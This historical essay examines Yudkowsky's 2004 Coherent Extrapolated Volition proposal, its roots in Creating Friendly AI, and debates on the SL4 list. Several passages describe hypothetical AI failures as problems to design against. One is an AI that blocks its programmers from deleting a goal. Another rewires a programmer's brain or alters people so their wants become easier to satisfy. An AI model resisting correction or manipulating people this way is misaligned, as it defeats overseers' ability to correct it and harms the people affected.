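# How the SL4 mailing list received Yudkowsky's "Coherent Extrapolated Volition" in 2004

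## What did the 2004 essay change in Yudkowsky's theory of Friendly AI?

SL4, short for "Shock Level Four", was a mailing list with an attached wiki that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded for discussing the Singularity and Friendly AI. Yudkowsky and his colleagues used "the Singularity" to mean the use of technology to create intelligence greater than human. "Friendly AI" is Yudkowsky's term for an AI that improves itself while its goals stay beneficial to humanity, and "Friendliness" is his word for the goal. In May 2004 he posted an essay on the wiki about what that goal should be, which he first called "Collective Volition" and later *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, or CEV (Yudkowsky, 2004). He proposed that the first superintelligent AI should work out what humanity would want if people were better informed and wiser, and be guided by the answer.

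Yudkowsky was then Research Fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), a very small nonprofit that later renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In *The SIAI Voice*, a bulletin he posted to SL4 on 18 May, its new executive director, Tyler Emerson (2004), reported two confirmed members of a development team, asked for $10,000 in matching pledges towards a subsistence salary for Yudkowsky, and thanked donors, some of whom gave $10 a month. SIAI nevertheless planned to write the world's first artificial general intelligence, a "seed AI" that could rewrite and improve its own code. Emerson described the theory of intelligence as nearly complete but said the theory of Friendliness still needed a great deal of work. He also said that SIAI's policy was not to start such a project without proof that the result would be good for all of humanity. Members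 of the list therefore had some reason to read the essay as a statement of intent.

### The design of 2001

The essay updated a theory that Yudkowsky had published three years earlier. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (CFAI; Yudkowsky, 2001) set out at nearly book length how to build an AI that would let its makers correct it. Suppose an AI has three top-level goals and treats them as correct by definition. The programmers decide that the third was a mistake and try to delete it. If the AI blocks the change, its future self will pursue all three goals instead of two. That future is better by the standard of its present goals, so it blocks the change. The AI would defend a badly chosen goal as firmly as a good one, because the argument is the same whatever the goals are.

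CFAI illustrates a problem with fixing this by adding a higher goal of keeping the programmers satisfied. In an imagined dialogue, an AI with that goal offers to rewire its programmer's brain for maximum satisfaction.

Yudkowsky called his own remedy external reference semantics. The AI treats its goals as hypotheses about something outside itself, like its beliefs about the colour of the sky. Its current description of Friendliness (his example begins "Fulfill requests, don't violate volitions") is its best approximation so far. Editing that description does not change Friendliness, any more than editing the concept "sky" would turn the sky green.

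If goals are hypotheses, there can be evidence for and against them, and most of a young AI's evidence is what its programmers type. Yudkowsky gave the example of an AI that starts out 90% confident that some action X is Friendly. He imagined 100,000 possible worlds and divided them by whether X really is Friendly and what the programmer says about it.

| The programmer says | Worlds where X is Friendly | Worlds where X is unFriendly | Resulting probability that X is Friendly |
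|---|---|---|---|
| "X is Friendly" | 72,000 | 100 | 99.86% |
| "X is unFriendly" | 9 | 9,000 | 0.10% |
| nothing | 17,991 | 900 | 95.24% |

A single remark from the programmer nearly settles the matter either way, even though the AI starts with a strong opinion. Silence counts as slight approval, because programmers are more likely to speak up about something bad.

The AI's uncertainty about its goals gives it a reason to accept correction from its programmers, so the design needs no separate command to obey. If a plan has a 90% chance of fitting the current description of Friendliness, and the description has a 90% chance of being right, the plan has an 81% chance of hitting the real target. For most choices, the doubt about the description affects every option equally and can be ignored. It matters when one option would cut the AI off from its programmers, because by staying in contact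 the AI might learn enough to reduce the 10% chance that the description is wrong.

Yudkowsky admitted that this design was awkwardly circular. The AI trusts the programmers' statements because the programmers have told it that their statements are trustworthy. If it has any independent reason to suspect that they are lying or deluded, further statements from them won't remove the suspicion. He therefore added a second layer, "causal validity semantics", under which the AI regards its own code and goals as the product of what its makers were trying to do, and so can look for their mistakes. Such an AI could in principle repair errors in its goals, in the architecture that handles goals, and in the philosophy behind both. If someone later wrote a better book called *Creating Friendlier AI*, the ideal AI would redesign itself to follow it. Yudkowsky hoped for so much convergence that it would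 hardly matter which team had programmed the AI, though he called his conclusion about the AI's powers of moral reasoning very tentative.

CFAI left rather unclear what all this machinery was supposed to converge on. Early in the document, Yudkowsky conceded that he had not yet said what Friendly behaviour is. He offered a summary, "the elimination of involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity", but meant it for human readers, not for an AI. A later section is titled "The Actual Definition of Friendliness", but its terms left at least one reader dissatisfied.

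### Hibbard's complaints

On 9 May 2003 Bill Hibbard, who had published a book with his own plan for safe AI, sent SL4 and a second mailing list a critique of CFAI and of the shorter guidelines that SIAI had drawn from it. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Hibbard (2003) objected that the guidelines relied on the words "valid", "good" and "mistaken", and on the phrase "programmers' intentions", and that he could find no rigorous standard for any of them, even in the longer documents. By Hibbard's summary, the definition of Friendliness required the AI to separate human minds into layers (what all humans share, what varies among them, and individual personality) and to arrive at a "normative altruism" based on the first two. Only a superintelligence could do that, so until then the programmers would choose the values that guided the machine.

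Hibbard's worry about the vocabulary was at bottom political. He expected corporations and governments to own the most powerful machines, the ones that run on five-billion-dollar computers, and to fill in any undefined word with profit or military power. Only a public movement, he argued, could force such organisations to protect everyone's interests, and it would have to work through government regulation and an agency that monitored AI development. In CFAI Yudkowsky had dismissed regulation as likely to prove unworkable and had relied on the most advanced projects attracting the researchers best able to handle the problem. Hibbard thought that history taught otherwise about trusting the good intentions of individuals. (He also held that CFAI rested on too narrow a model of intelligence, one that neglected learning from reinforcement.)

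Yudkowsky (2003) replied within a day in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*. He conceded the point about undefined words, writing that "CFAI is confessedly incomplete." He said a finished theory would have to describe everything in terms of things that physically exist, sensory information that reaches the AI, and computations the AI knows how to perform.

Yudkowsky conceded nothing on politics. He argued that anyone who knew how to give an AI a chosen set of values could just as easily give it values representative of humanity, and that anyone who tried to build in profit or power would lack the understanding needed to avoid destroying the world, themselves included. He wanted an AI capable of moral improvement, built by "a fair, species-representative method", and thought that a commitment to that standard would leave people with nothing to fight over. He also attributed much of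 his disagreement with Hibbard to their different forecasts. Hibbard's recommendations, as he read them, assumed that many AIs would enter society gradually as tools of their owners, whereas he was concerned with an AI that would improve itself very rapidly and outpace everything else. Later that month Yudkowsky told the list that "there is no divine right of democracy", and Hibbard complained of contempt for the general public.

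Yudkowsky's reply deals better with accidents than with motives. Even if fair methods are easy to devise once the technique exists, somebody still has to choose to use one. Hibbard had asked for a safeguard, but Yudkowsky relied here on a guess about character. He expected people to choose a fair method because he found it hard to believe that a person could master the art and then do something "small and mean" with it.

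### The proposal of 2004

A year later Yudkowsky had an answer to what Friendliness is. It starts from the difference between what people decide and what they may be said to want. Suppose Fred must choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. He decides on box A, guessing that the diamond is there, but it is in box B. In an obvious sense he wants box B, and Yudkowsky called what Fred wants in this sense his volition. CEV applies the idea to all of humanity and to much harder questions.

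In the essay's best-known passage, Yudkowsky defines humanity's coherent extrapolated volition as "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", if we were closer to the people we would like to be, and if we "had grown up farther together". Knowing more corrects errors like Fred's. Thinking faster accounts for the better plan that a person would find and prefer after another week's thought. The clause about the people we would like to be discounts desires that we would disown on reflection, such as a hatred we hope to outgrow. Growing up together is included because people form their moral views in company, so a prediction that had each person mature alone in a padded cell would get those views wrong. The AI is to act where the extrapolated wishes of many people agree, and to leave options open where they diverge. People's own views on how to carry out the extrapolation also count. Yudkowsky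 proposed spread, muddle and distance as three rough measures of how far to trust the result.

Yudkowsky used "dynamic" to mean any procedure that takes in knowledge about people and outputs a volition. The programmers write only the initial dynamic, and its most important use is to find its own replacement. Yudkowsky wanted it to be good enough that one could ask it what procedure for extrapolating volitions we would want, then what the code of a Friendly AI should look like, and, most generally, for "a piece of code that humanity wants to run". The answer might be a better version of CEV, a legislature, a constitution, a god, or something that isn't an AI at all. The programmers could therefore get a lot wrong without doing lasting damage, provided that the initial dynamic worked well enough to answer very complicated questions. That is a large condition, and Yudkowsky acknowledged that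 nobody can bootstrap from nothing.

In a first draft he had run this purpose together with another, as he confessed in a passage that pronounces the essay already obsolete. The other purpose was CEV as a "Nice Place to Live", a lasting arrangement in which humanity lives inside a world that its own extrapolated volition governs. He found the prospect attractive and sketched some features of it. There would be a small number of background rules, more like laws of nature than like statutes, and people could learn and understand all of them in a reasonable time. (A present-day example of such a rule is that people age, weaken and die, which he would have liked to see reversed.)

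Yudkowsky decided that none of these rules belonged in the initial dynamic, because each one is a guess that adds complexity and another chance of error. The rules matter only if humanity does want to live under them, and a decent initial dynamic could discover that without help. Some of them are also very hard to remove. For example, if the initial dynamic makes every change subject to compromise among everybody's wishes, people who would prefer a different arrangement must compromise even over how to get rid of compromise. For this reason he demoted his own rules about how much agreement the AI needs before it acts, and allowed them into the initial dynamic only if they would not obstruct a move to something better.

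### How sharp was the break?

The plainest change is that the 2004 essay defined what a Friendly AI should aim for. The AI of 2001 was to treat its goals as approximations to something, and it depended heavily on its programmers for information about what that was. "Coherent Extrapolated Volition" defined it as what humankind would decide under the conditions of the formula. This lowered the programmers' standing. They had been the AI's main source of evidence about right and wrong, but now they would write a first draft, and the evidence would come from models of everybody's mind.

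The structure around that content is much older, as an email of 12 June 2004 shows. Michael Roy Ames, a list member, had found it confusing to speak of a collective volition *doing* anything, since he took it for data that the AI consults to learn what humans want. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Re: Collective Volition: Wanting vs Doing*, replied that this picture was wrong. An AI with the fixed goal of satisfying human wants could succeed by altering humans until their wants were easy to satisfy, which is the same brain-rewiring failure as in the 2001 dialogue. The AI should instead treat its own decision-making as "an approximation to what extrapolated humankind would decide". In CFAI too, the AI's goals were approximations to something beyond its current description of them.

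In the email, Yudkowsky added one refinement to the older design by asking what people would *decide* and treating what they would *want* as a special case. Decision theorists often model an agent as maximising expected utility, that is, choosing the act whose possible outcomes, weighted by probability, have the highest total value. Humans do not work like that, so there is no utility function in their heads for an AI to copy. Some choices also come before any utility function, such as whether to seek the best outcome or settle for a good enough one, and asking what humans would decide covers those too. He said he did not know how to define this formally.

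Yudkowsky's treatment of objective morality also changed, though less than it might seem. In 2001 he left open whether moral truth exists independently of humans, and wanted an AI that could cope either way. In the 2004 essay, such a truth can influence the AI only through people. If some moral argument is so compelling that every open-minded human must accept it, then extrapolated humans will accept it, and the AI will follow them. But he had already argued in CFAI that the AI ultimately gets its purpose from humans, and the "species-representative method" in his reply to Hibbard developed that idea further.

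Yudkowsky's own account in the essay agrees with this. He recalled that he had first asked what would happen if the programmers did not get it right on the first try, and that he had "flinched away" from the content of Friendliness and focused on its structure instead. He thought his earlier thinking had been far from the correct theory, but he could see "the foundations of the extrapolated volition model" in it. The text of CFAI supports his view that the two theories are continuous.

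The essay adds almost nothing to the engineering of Friendly AI, and Yudkowsky was emphatic that he had not meant it to. For example, the step from a person's brain state to that person's volition appears as "something complicated". He divided Friendly AI into three problems: keeping a goal stable while the AI rewrites itself, choosing something nice for the AI to do, and designing a framework for the goal that does not wipe out the human species by accident. CEV is his answer to the second, which he ranked between the other two in theoretical difficulty. He compared describing CEV to explaining why one wants to fly to London, as opposed to explaining a Boeing 747.

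The essay therefore only partly answered Hibbard's complaint about vocabulary. In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, Hibbard (2005) granted that the new theory no longer relied on words like "good" and "mistaken". But where the meaning of those words had been obscure, it was now unclear how the extrapolation would work. His complaint about politics still applied. Yudkowsky hoped that people would have no motive to fight over the design of a procedure that drew on everyone's wishes, and he still considered arguments about who controls AI a distraction from the technical work.

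### Publication, the change of name and the fee

In June 2004 the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, published Yudkowsky's announcement of the essay under the heading "Update to Friendly AI theory". He gave the title as "Collective Volition", directed readers to the SL4 wiki, and warned that the essay was not technical. He joked that if he heard no objections before the Singularity, he would assume the entire human species was happy with the plan.

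It is unclear when "Collective" became "Coherent". The version now in circulation has the later title and the date 2004, but the new name took hold slowly. In August 2005, Ben Goertzel wrote of a "Collective Volition Extrapolator" and then of "building a CEV" in *Iterated Collective Volition Extrapolation*, a message to the list. That December, Hibbard still called the proposal CV, which he expanded as "collective extrapolated volition". *Re: Extrapolated volition*, a message from November 2005, described a knee-jerk reaction against the word "collective" among the list's "devoted individualists". That reaction is a likely motive for the change, but this is a guess.

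The essay also came with a rule for the list. Yudkowsky feared that a definite proposal would tempt people to speculate about what humanity's extrapolated volition would choose, which he considered great fun but useless. As an experiment, he allowed members to argue about the output of CEV, or the kind of world it would create, only if they donated to SIAI. They could give $10 for 48 hours, $50 for a month, $200 for a year, or $1,000 for a pass lasting until the Singularity. Past donations counted. According to the figures in Emerson's bulletin, two of the donors for March and April had already given enough for the permanent pass, Edwin Evans with $7,000 and Mikko Rauhala with $1,200.

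Technical discussion and pointing out problems with the proposal were free. But problems were hard to separate cleanly from speculation, since a natural way to object to CEV is to describe something dreadful it might do. Yudkowsky anticipated this and promised to charge anyone who presented speculation as a problem by adding "which could be a problem if". No record has surfaced of him sending such a bill, or of anyone paying the fee to join an argument.

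## Can an AI work out what people would want?

Yudkowsky's fee did not apply to questions about whether the extrapolation could work, and people had already asked him several. He ended the essay with ten "Previously Asked Questions" and his answers. He named the people who asked some of them and labelled the others only "Frequently Asked", and all appear as he chose to print them. Four concern the extrapolation itself. Michael Roy Ames raised a further objection by email, about what the AI should do with people's wishes once it knows them.

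### Fred's two wishes

In the two-box example, Fred asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. A helper who knew this could explain the mistake, let Fred look inside, hand him box B, or quietly move the diamond. Yudkowsky described the problem with simply handing over box A in four ways. Fred would be disappointed when he opened it. He would predictably look back and wish he had chosen the other box. He had wanted "the box containing the diamond" all along. If he had known where the diamond was, he would have asked for box B.

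All four point to the same box, so it is easy to talk of what Fred really wants. In other cases they can differ. If someone slips a man a drug that leaves him permanently content, he may never feel disappointment or regret, yet he would have refused the drug if asked. Yudkowsky defined CEV mainly by what people would choose if they knew more, though he also counted what they would come to regret.

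Fred's other wish is to kill a man named Steve, who he says hurts people and has to be stopped. Yudkowsky imagined looking into Fred's mind and finding that he wants Steve dead because he hates him, and that the public-spirited reason is a rationalisation. Fred also believes that hatred is never a proper reason to kill, and he hopes to grow one day into "a celestial being of pure energy" who hates nobody. The celestial beings are a local myth, but his wish to be free of hatred will predictably outlast his belief in them and grow stronger over the years. With less hatred in him, Fred would reject the plan and be horrified at his earlier self. Yudkowsky concluded that Fred's volition does not include killing Steve.

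Fred is mistaken about his own motives, but telling him so might not change his mind, so the extrapolation also involves imagining him with less hatred. One could just as well weaken his conscience instead, and that Fred might regret his squeamishness. The reason to choose the first change is that Fred wants to lose his hatred and does not want to lose his conscience. Yudkowsky drew a similar distinction between "human", which is what we are, and "humane", which is what we, being human, wish we were. The argument works for Fred as described, but the same procedure might give the opposite result for a man who was proud of his hatred.

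Yudkowsky suspected that the two cases seem so different partly because people cannot yet edit their own feelings. If they did so routinely, we might treat Fred's regret after losing his hatred the same way as his regret at the empty box. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to go beyond facts because he expected that some ordinary present-day practice would one day look as bad as slavery does now, and he wanted the AI to find it early. His candidates included keeping chimpanzees in cages and sending children to school.

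### How far to trust an extrapolation

Spread, muddle and distance describe what can go wrong on questions harder than the one about the boxes. Yudkowsky called these terms ad hoc and expected to replace them with something more elegant.

Spread is unpredictability. You might have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on things that are random, unknown or too hard to compute. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when you would not want the banana if you got it but would complain indignantly if you didn't. Fred could also be muddled about the boxes. If he refuses to consider that the diamond might be in box B, refuses to discuss what should happen if he is wrong, and is still indignant to find box A empty, there is no clear answer to what he wants.

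Distance measures how hard it would be to explain a volition to the person as he is now. It also depends on how firm the steps of the extrapolation were.

| Distance | Test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ground zero | What the person actually decides | Fred asks for box A |
| Short | The person would readily agree if someone explained it | Fred wants box B |
| Medium | It would seem obvious in retrospect, but only after long education and argument | Fred does not want to kill Steve |
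| Long | The present person finds it incomprehensible, not just outrageous | Our remote future selves prize cheesecake for reasons we cannot grasp |

Distance grows quickly as the question gets harder. Yudkowsky made Fred a hunter-gatherer from the Islets of Langerhans (actually clusters of cells in the pancreas) and asked what Fred would want the code of a Friendly AI to look like. Fred would need years of education, and would have to answer moral questions that he doesn't yet know how to ask. Chance events along the way would produce different Freds, who would probably write different AIs, and today's Fred might not recognise any of them. But some of his present wishes still apply. For example, he would not want an AI to turn the solar system into paperclips, even though he may never have heard of either.

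The cheesecake in the table comes from a rule of caution that the AI should need much better evidence for "do this" than for "don't do that". If there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will attach enormous value to cheesecake, that may be a poor reason to press cheesecake on people today, but it is probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. However, Yudkowsky then demoted this rule, along with others about influence, so the initial dynamic might not include it.

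Yudkowsky did not want people to extrapolate each other in this way, because they do it too unreliably and have too strong an evolved tendency to meddle in other people's lives "for their own good". In his view, if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, a human helper should accept his decision, and nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition over Fred's protests. He wanted different precautions for a very powerful AI. He thought a genie that warned Fred about a fatal wish and then granted it on his orders would be little better than a murderer. But an AI should have this extra freedom only if it is better than people at working out what Fred would want.

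### How would an AI do it?

Christian Rovner asked how the extrapolation would work, and whether it meant treating the volitions of present and past humans as a data set and extending the trends. Yudkowsky answered that he was thinking of a detailed model of each person's mind. The AI would use it to estimate the results of certain upgrades to that person: what would happen if he were given new knowledge or thought for a year, and what he would believe after growing up for fifty years. Yudkowsky wanted to define the question so that its answer was a simple matter of fact, which the AI could approach by ordinary reasoning from evidence.

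This answers Rovner's question. A model of a mind might predict an unprecedented change of heart, whereas a trend only continues in the direction opinion has already moved. But the difficulty now lies in choosing the "upgrades", because someone has to decide which knowledge to insert and in what order. If Fred's convictions would depend on whether he studied history or biology first, there is no single fact about what he would think until someone decides what he studies and when, and a scan of his brain won't settle that choice.

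Yudkowsky's partial remedy was to have the AI put such choices to the people concerned, asking whether Fred wants a given desire included in his volition before asking what that volition favours. Answering another questioner, Samantha Atkins, he explained how to keep this from becoming circular. The AI can't ask a flongier version of you to define "flongy", a word he made up, because it would need the definition to model that version. But it can work out what you would mean by wisdom if you had learned more and thought faster, then put the question again to that wiser self, keeping track of the growing distance from who you are now. The process has to start from the person as he is and from some definition that the programmers supply. Yudkowsky accepted that different reasonable definitions might lead to different end points, a possibility that Ben Goertzel took up in 2005. The problem of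 specifying the upgrades was still open.

He was more confident about what would happen if the modelling failed. If human judgement depended on some hidden power of carbon atoms that silicon could not match, the AI would find that it could not predict people's moral judgements, and the attempt would fail "early, visibly, and harmlessly". That is plausible for judgements people make today, because the AI can check its predictions against what they say, but it cannot check its predictions of what they would say after fifty years of growth that never takes place.

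### Simulated people

Yudkowsky marked as frequently asked a question about the opposite risk, that the models might be too accurate. If the AI can predict people only by simulating them in fine detail, the simulations may be people too. An AI that modelled all of humanity growing up for fifty years might then create billions of people, put them through decades of life, and switch them off.

Yudkowsky pointed out that people can roughly imagine one another without creating new people in their heads. Perfect simulation is impossible anyway because of quantum randomness, so he had only ever meant to predict the predictable general features of the outcome. A ban on sentient simulations might limit how accurately the AI could predict any one person, but predicting a whole population might still be feasible. He gave the example of an approximate extrapolation that gave 99% confidence that a perfect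 one would show between 78% and 82% of people agreeing with some proposition. This might be enough for the AI to write its own successor.

Opinion polls work on a similar principle. A pollster can estimate how a country will vote without knowing how any particular stranger will, because mistakes about individuals tend to cancel out unless they all lean the same way. If leaving out the details that would make a model sentient also makes every model a little too cold, or too agreeable, modelling billions more people will not correct the error. The 99% figure is also hard to check, since nobody would ever run the perfect extrapolation for comparison.

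Yudkowsky recognised the danger of systematic bias and wrote, "Ask me again about this problem in a year." Predicting populations is a reasonable approach, but he mostly postponed answering the objection. He added that the restriction might prevent the extrapolation from starting, or block it on particular moral questions, including what counts as a sentient simulation. He also conceded that CEV would fail as a solution if there were enough spread, because no one could then say what humanity wanted.

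### How accurate must it be?

Others asked how accurate and detailed the extrapolation would have to be. Yudkowsky explained that the detailed models he had described, of individual minds and their interactions, defined what the AI should try to approximate. Its actual calculations could be much cruder. How crude they could be depended on how much people wanted from the result, and he guessed that they wanted rather little: "emergency first aid to human civilization", with humanity left to do its own work and decide its own future. In that case, the AI would only need to find measures that were good enough across most of the ways people's wishes might develop. Even present-day people, guessing from very little information, might get some of these right.

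If the uncertainty was too great even for that, a young Friendly AI was supposed to leave the problem pending and call a programmer, suspend itself, or shut down in a controlled way, rather than guess.

This is a good answer for emergencies, because predicting that people would not want a plague to kill them takes no deep model of anyone's mind. But Yudkowsky also wanted the initial dynamic to find out what code humanity would want to run in its place, and he considered this use more important. He had put the same question to Fred the hunter-gatherer to show how far an extrapolation may have to go. The modest standard of accuracy therefore suits emergencies much better than it suits the search for a successor.

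### Deciding and wanting

Even a perfect prediction of what people would want doesn't settle what the AI should do with it. Ames had assumed that the AI would consult the collective volition as data, then find a way to get from the existing situation to the desired one without "breaking any eggs". Yudkowsky replied on 12 June 2004, agreeing that his wording had been confusing but warning that an AI built to satisfy people's wants might change the people.

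His argument starts from a simplification that he later rejects, that humans maximise expected utility, each with a utility function that assigns values to outcomes. One could then give the AI the goal of satisfying human utility functions, or transfer the functions themselves to the AI. To take an example that is not in the email, suppose Fred's function gives a diamond 10 points and a pebble none. An AI that scores itself by Fred's satisfaction gets 10 points for finding him a diamond, but also for altering his brain so that he values pebbles at 10 points and then giving him one. If pebbles are easier to find, it will alter his brain. An AI that has Fred's original function still gives a pebble no points, so it gains nothing by changing what he likes.

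The transfer cannot work quite like this, because humans have no such functions to copy and sometimes have to choose which kind of calculation to use. One of Yudkowsky's examples, which alludes to a paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is whether to use a version of the theory that allows infinite utilities. The choice matters because adding a benefit to an infinite total does not increase the total. According to Yudkowsky, Mitchell Porter was concerned about how to choose between such systems. A utility function cannot easily settle that, because anyone who writes one down has already chosen a system.

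Yudkowsky therefore proposed to treat a person as a process that produces decisions, and to derive any utility function from those decisions. He noted that the original mathematics also started from decisions, and showed that if they obey certain rules of consistency, they can be summarised as maximising expected utility. Where a person's decisions break the rules, the summary fails, but the AI can still ask what the person would decide. For Porter's problem, Yudkowsky advised asking that question instead of what the person would want.

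Yudkowsky even ruled out an AI with the permanent goal "Do what extrapolated humankind would decide," because it would still be an independent agent trying to satisfy something outside itself. In his design, the AI's decisions, including those about its own code, were to approximate the decisions of extrapolated humankind. If everything worked, the AI would be "transparent", in the sense that switching it on would amount to letting extrapolated humankind act, and humankind might choose to run something else in the AI's place.

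This answers Ames, and it explains why an AI of the intended kind would have no motive to make people easier to please. It answers Porter less fully. Most people have no view about infinite utilities, so the AI would have to extrapolate those people a long way before they could decide anything, and the step from decisions to utilities still had no formal definition.

### Disagreeing with the result

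In another question printed in the essay, Philip Sutton asked what happens if someone disagrees with the CEV. Yudkowsky began by teasing him for speculating about outcomes. He thought it silly, and even harmful, for people to argue with their own extrapolated volition, because they would be inventing reasons against a good answer they would otherwise have reached.

But he then took the dissenter's side. If he himself disagreed with humanity's CEV, he might have missed something, or he might just be an ornery person who would find fault with anything. It was also possible that his own extrapolated volition differed from humanity's, or that the extrapolation was wrong. "A CEV has no moral authority", he wrote, and he would not be under the slightest obligation to change his opinions to match it. He needed to make his own decisions so that he could one day "grow up and vote". (He expected direct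 voting to take over once people were wise enough that their decisions no longer clashed so badly with their volitions.)

For similar reasons he guessed that a CEV would do harm if it argued with people or even showed its reasoning, and he wanted one that would "shut up and help". He thought people might stop inventing their own philosophies and consult their volitions instead, then find that they knew no other method.

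Dissenters do not have to defer to the result, which partly answers Sutton. But this would help them little in practice, because the AI would keep acting and someone who suspected an error in the extrapolation could not examine the reasoning to find it. Fred's informed refusal would settle the matter between humans, whereas under CEV it carries some weight but the AI may override it if it predicts that he would later be horrified by his choice.

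## Whose wishes count, and who decides?

Under CEV, an AI could override Fred's decision because a wiser Fred would regret it, or because other people's extrapolated wishes conflicted with it. Christian Rovner, Samantha Atkins and a questioner who signed as XR7 pressed Yudkowsky on how he could justify that power and who would hold it. Their questions all come from the essay's Previously Asked Questions.

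### Why include everyone?

Yudkowsky wanted the initial dynamic to draw on every living human, about six billion people in 2004. Animals and future generations would count only to the extent that living people's extrapolated wishes took them into account. The programmers' wishes would get no extra weight, because he considered the programmers "ordinary shmucks".

People also disagree about what is fair. Yudkowsky imagined a man named Dennis who thinks it fair that he should own the world and objects that CEV is unfair. Yudkowsky addressed his reply to everyone except Dennis. He would take advice on whose wishes to follow, but would first delete the adviser's own name from it. Since advisers could not recommend themselves, they would have little reason to recommend Dennis.

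Yudkowsky developed the idea in answer to people who asked what would happen if al-Qaeda programmers wrote an AI. He first replied that they would fill the solar system with tiny copies of the Qur'an. He added that a careless university team would fill it with tiny smiley faces, which would be just as fatal, and was far more likely to build an AI first.

He then made the case harder by supposing that the terrorists are brilliant enough to solve the technical problems. They still want to reduce Israel and the United States to ash, but they also fear that some mistake of their own might ruin the future of Islam. One of them asks what advice they would give an atheistic American Jew who was writing a superintelligence, so that even he could not ruin that future. Telling him to obey the Qur'an would be useless because he would ignore it. They need advice that he would accept and that could still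 rescue him from errors he cannot see. The best argument they could give him is that he would want them to follow the same advice.

Yudkowsky put himself in the atheist's place and worked out what Muslims would tell him. They would tell him to extrapolate a wiser self rather than trust his present one, and to include other people because even the wiser self might keep too many of his mistakes. They could not expect him to include only Muslims, so they would tell him to include the whole world. Because only about a quarter of the world was Muslim, they would also ask him to extrapolate to medium distance, which they would think was far enough for everyone to see the light of Islam.

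Yudkowsky's argument depends on the terrorists doubting their beliefs, as he imagined them doing. Terrorists who were certain could want him to include everyone while including only Muslims in their own project, because they would see no similarity between his errors and their convictions. Yudkowsky set aside projects run by people like Dennis and projects without this kind of caution, and said he didn't know whether the rest would have anything to fight over. That leaves out the people Hibbard feared most, and in 2005 Hibbard cited this part of the essay as discounting politics before the Singularity.

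Atkins had another reason to doubt that everyone should count. He thought the most desirable volition might belong to a rare individual or a small group, and that most people might come to share it only when they were wiser. Yudkowsky replied that he wanted the AI to estimate what most people would decide when wiser, and that it could recognise the wise few only by using somebody's judgement of wisdom. Extrapolated humanity might choose to give wise and kind people more weight, an idea he disliked, but a majority would have to decide how to judge those qualities. Programmers who wrote in their own test would, he said, be "taking over the world by proxy". He also argued that if the best people alive were not good enough, the AI would have to extrapolate them further, so it might as well extrapolate everyone.

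This handles Atkins's case if the rest of humanity would eventually agree with the few who are right. If the rest would never agree, however much they learned, CEV follows the rest.

### How wishes add up

Yudkowsky proposed combining everyone's wishes according to their coherence, not by a simple majority vote. By coherence he meant strong agreement among many people's extrapolated volitions, each clear and predictable on the point in question, with no strong disagreement. Coherence rises as more people actively agree, and as they hold the wish with stronger feeling or a more settled philosophy. It falls as more people actively disagree, but muddled opposition lowers it less.

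In Yudkowsky's example, a strong, unmuddled preference of 10% of humanity might counter a minor, muddled preference of 60%. He gave no formula, but invented weights can illustrate the idea. If each percentage point of the majority had a weight of 0.1 and each point of the minority 0.9, the majority would score 60 × 0.1 = 6 and the minority 10 × 0.9 = 9, so the minority would prevail. If the majority's weight were 0.2 instead, the majority would win by 12 to 9. The result therefore depends heavily on how the AI measures the strength of a wish and compares it between people, and Yudkowsky offered no method for either. A fanatic with no doubts would seem to outweigh a thoughtful person with several, unless the extrapolation first removed the fanaticism.

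Yudkowsky wanted the AI to require more agreement, as well as more evidence, for "do this" than for "don't do this". It would need the least agreement to keep humanity out of a narrow range of futures, because that leaves nearly everything else open, and the most to steer humanity into a narrow range. Suppose people's extrapolated wishes are against one form of government and, less firmly, in favour of another. The AI might have enough agreement to rule out the first but not to impose the second.

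But Yudkowsky soon made these rules, among others, optional. That left the first version of CEV with no settled rule for combining people's wishes, only the instruction to find out what humanity wants.

Several people asked how the AI would force wishes to cohere. Yudkowsky answered that it would not, and that humanity might not want anything coherent. But he expected a fair amount of agreement, because many disputes would disappear if people knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they wished to be. He also thought that wishes based on love would reinforce each other, while those based on hatred would cancel out. In his example, Israelis and Palestinians hate each other, so their wishes conflict, but Gandhi and Martin Luther King love everyone, so their wishes add up like the photons in a laser.

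The comparison with a laser works for two groups that hate each other, but not for a small group that most of the world despises, because those hatreds all have the same target. Only other parts of the extrapolation, such as people's wish to hate less, could protect that group.

If no coherent answer emerged, Yudkowsky would let the AI try a few other plausible definitions of "want". It could, for instance, vary how far it extrapolated and try two orders of evaluation. It was to look only for coherence and accept an adequate result. A Last Judge, a person who could approve or reject the outcome, would check that the answer made sense. If none of this worked, the attempt should fail.

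### Rovner's objection

Rovner quoted two of Yudkowsky's passages and said they made him very uncomfortable, though he could not at first explain why. In one, Yudkowsky imagined discovering later that he belonged to the 5% of humanity whose philosophies work out to pure libertarianism, and that he had thrown away his one chance to free everyone. He wrote "the hell with it", since that outcome was better than being dead.

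The other passage comes from a discussion of what would happen if only 20% of humanity were nice, even after extrapolation. The selfish 80% would not vote themselves into hell, but they might pass a rule letting anyone with computing power do anything with it, including creating innocent minds and torturing them, because they would lose nothing by it. They might also take away the other 20%'s say, or make sure that they grew up selfish too. Yudkowsky called this "a real possibility" under CEV as he then understood it.

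Rovner worried that nothing in the procedure would stop a majority from overriding inalienable rights. Yudkowsky replied that Rovner thought certain things wrong regardless of anyone's opinion, and that CEV would put them to a majority vote. But he argued that an AI can learn about an inalienable right only from people who believe in it, and if most of extrapolated humanity did not, the majority might win. He saw no way to prevent this without, in effect, taking over the world, and he thought his imaginary terrorists would sharply accuse him of doing that if he began to write in a bill of rights.

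Rovner could not see how the conclusion followed. Yudkowsky asked whether Rovner would want a small minority's idea of an inalienable right to have power over him if he didn't share that idea. "Not over me, but over themselves," Rovner answered. Yudkowsky said that this would be an individual dynamic, fixed by the structure. In other words, the programmers would have decided in advance that each person controls his own life and nobody else's.

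Rovner then narrowed his complaint. He was no longer sure there was a "right thing" for CEV to do, but it did not sound right to him that CEV could coerce particular people. Yudkowsky admitted that CEV could in theory do "arbitrarily awful things" if the extrapolation failed to bring out the best in people. He pointed to the Last Judge, or whatever other check the finished theory might require, and insisted that either humanity or the programmers had to have the power to determine the outcome.

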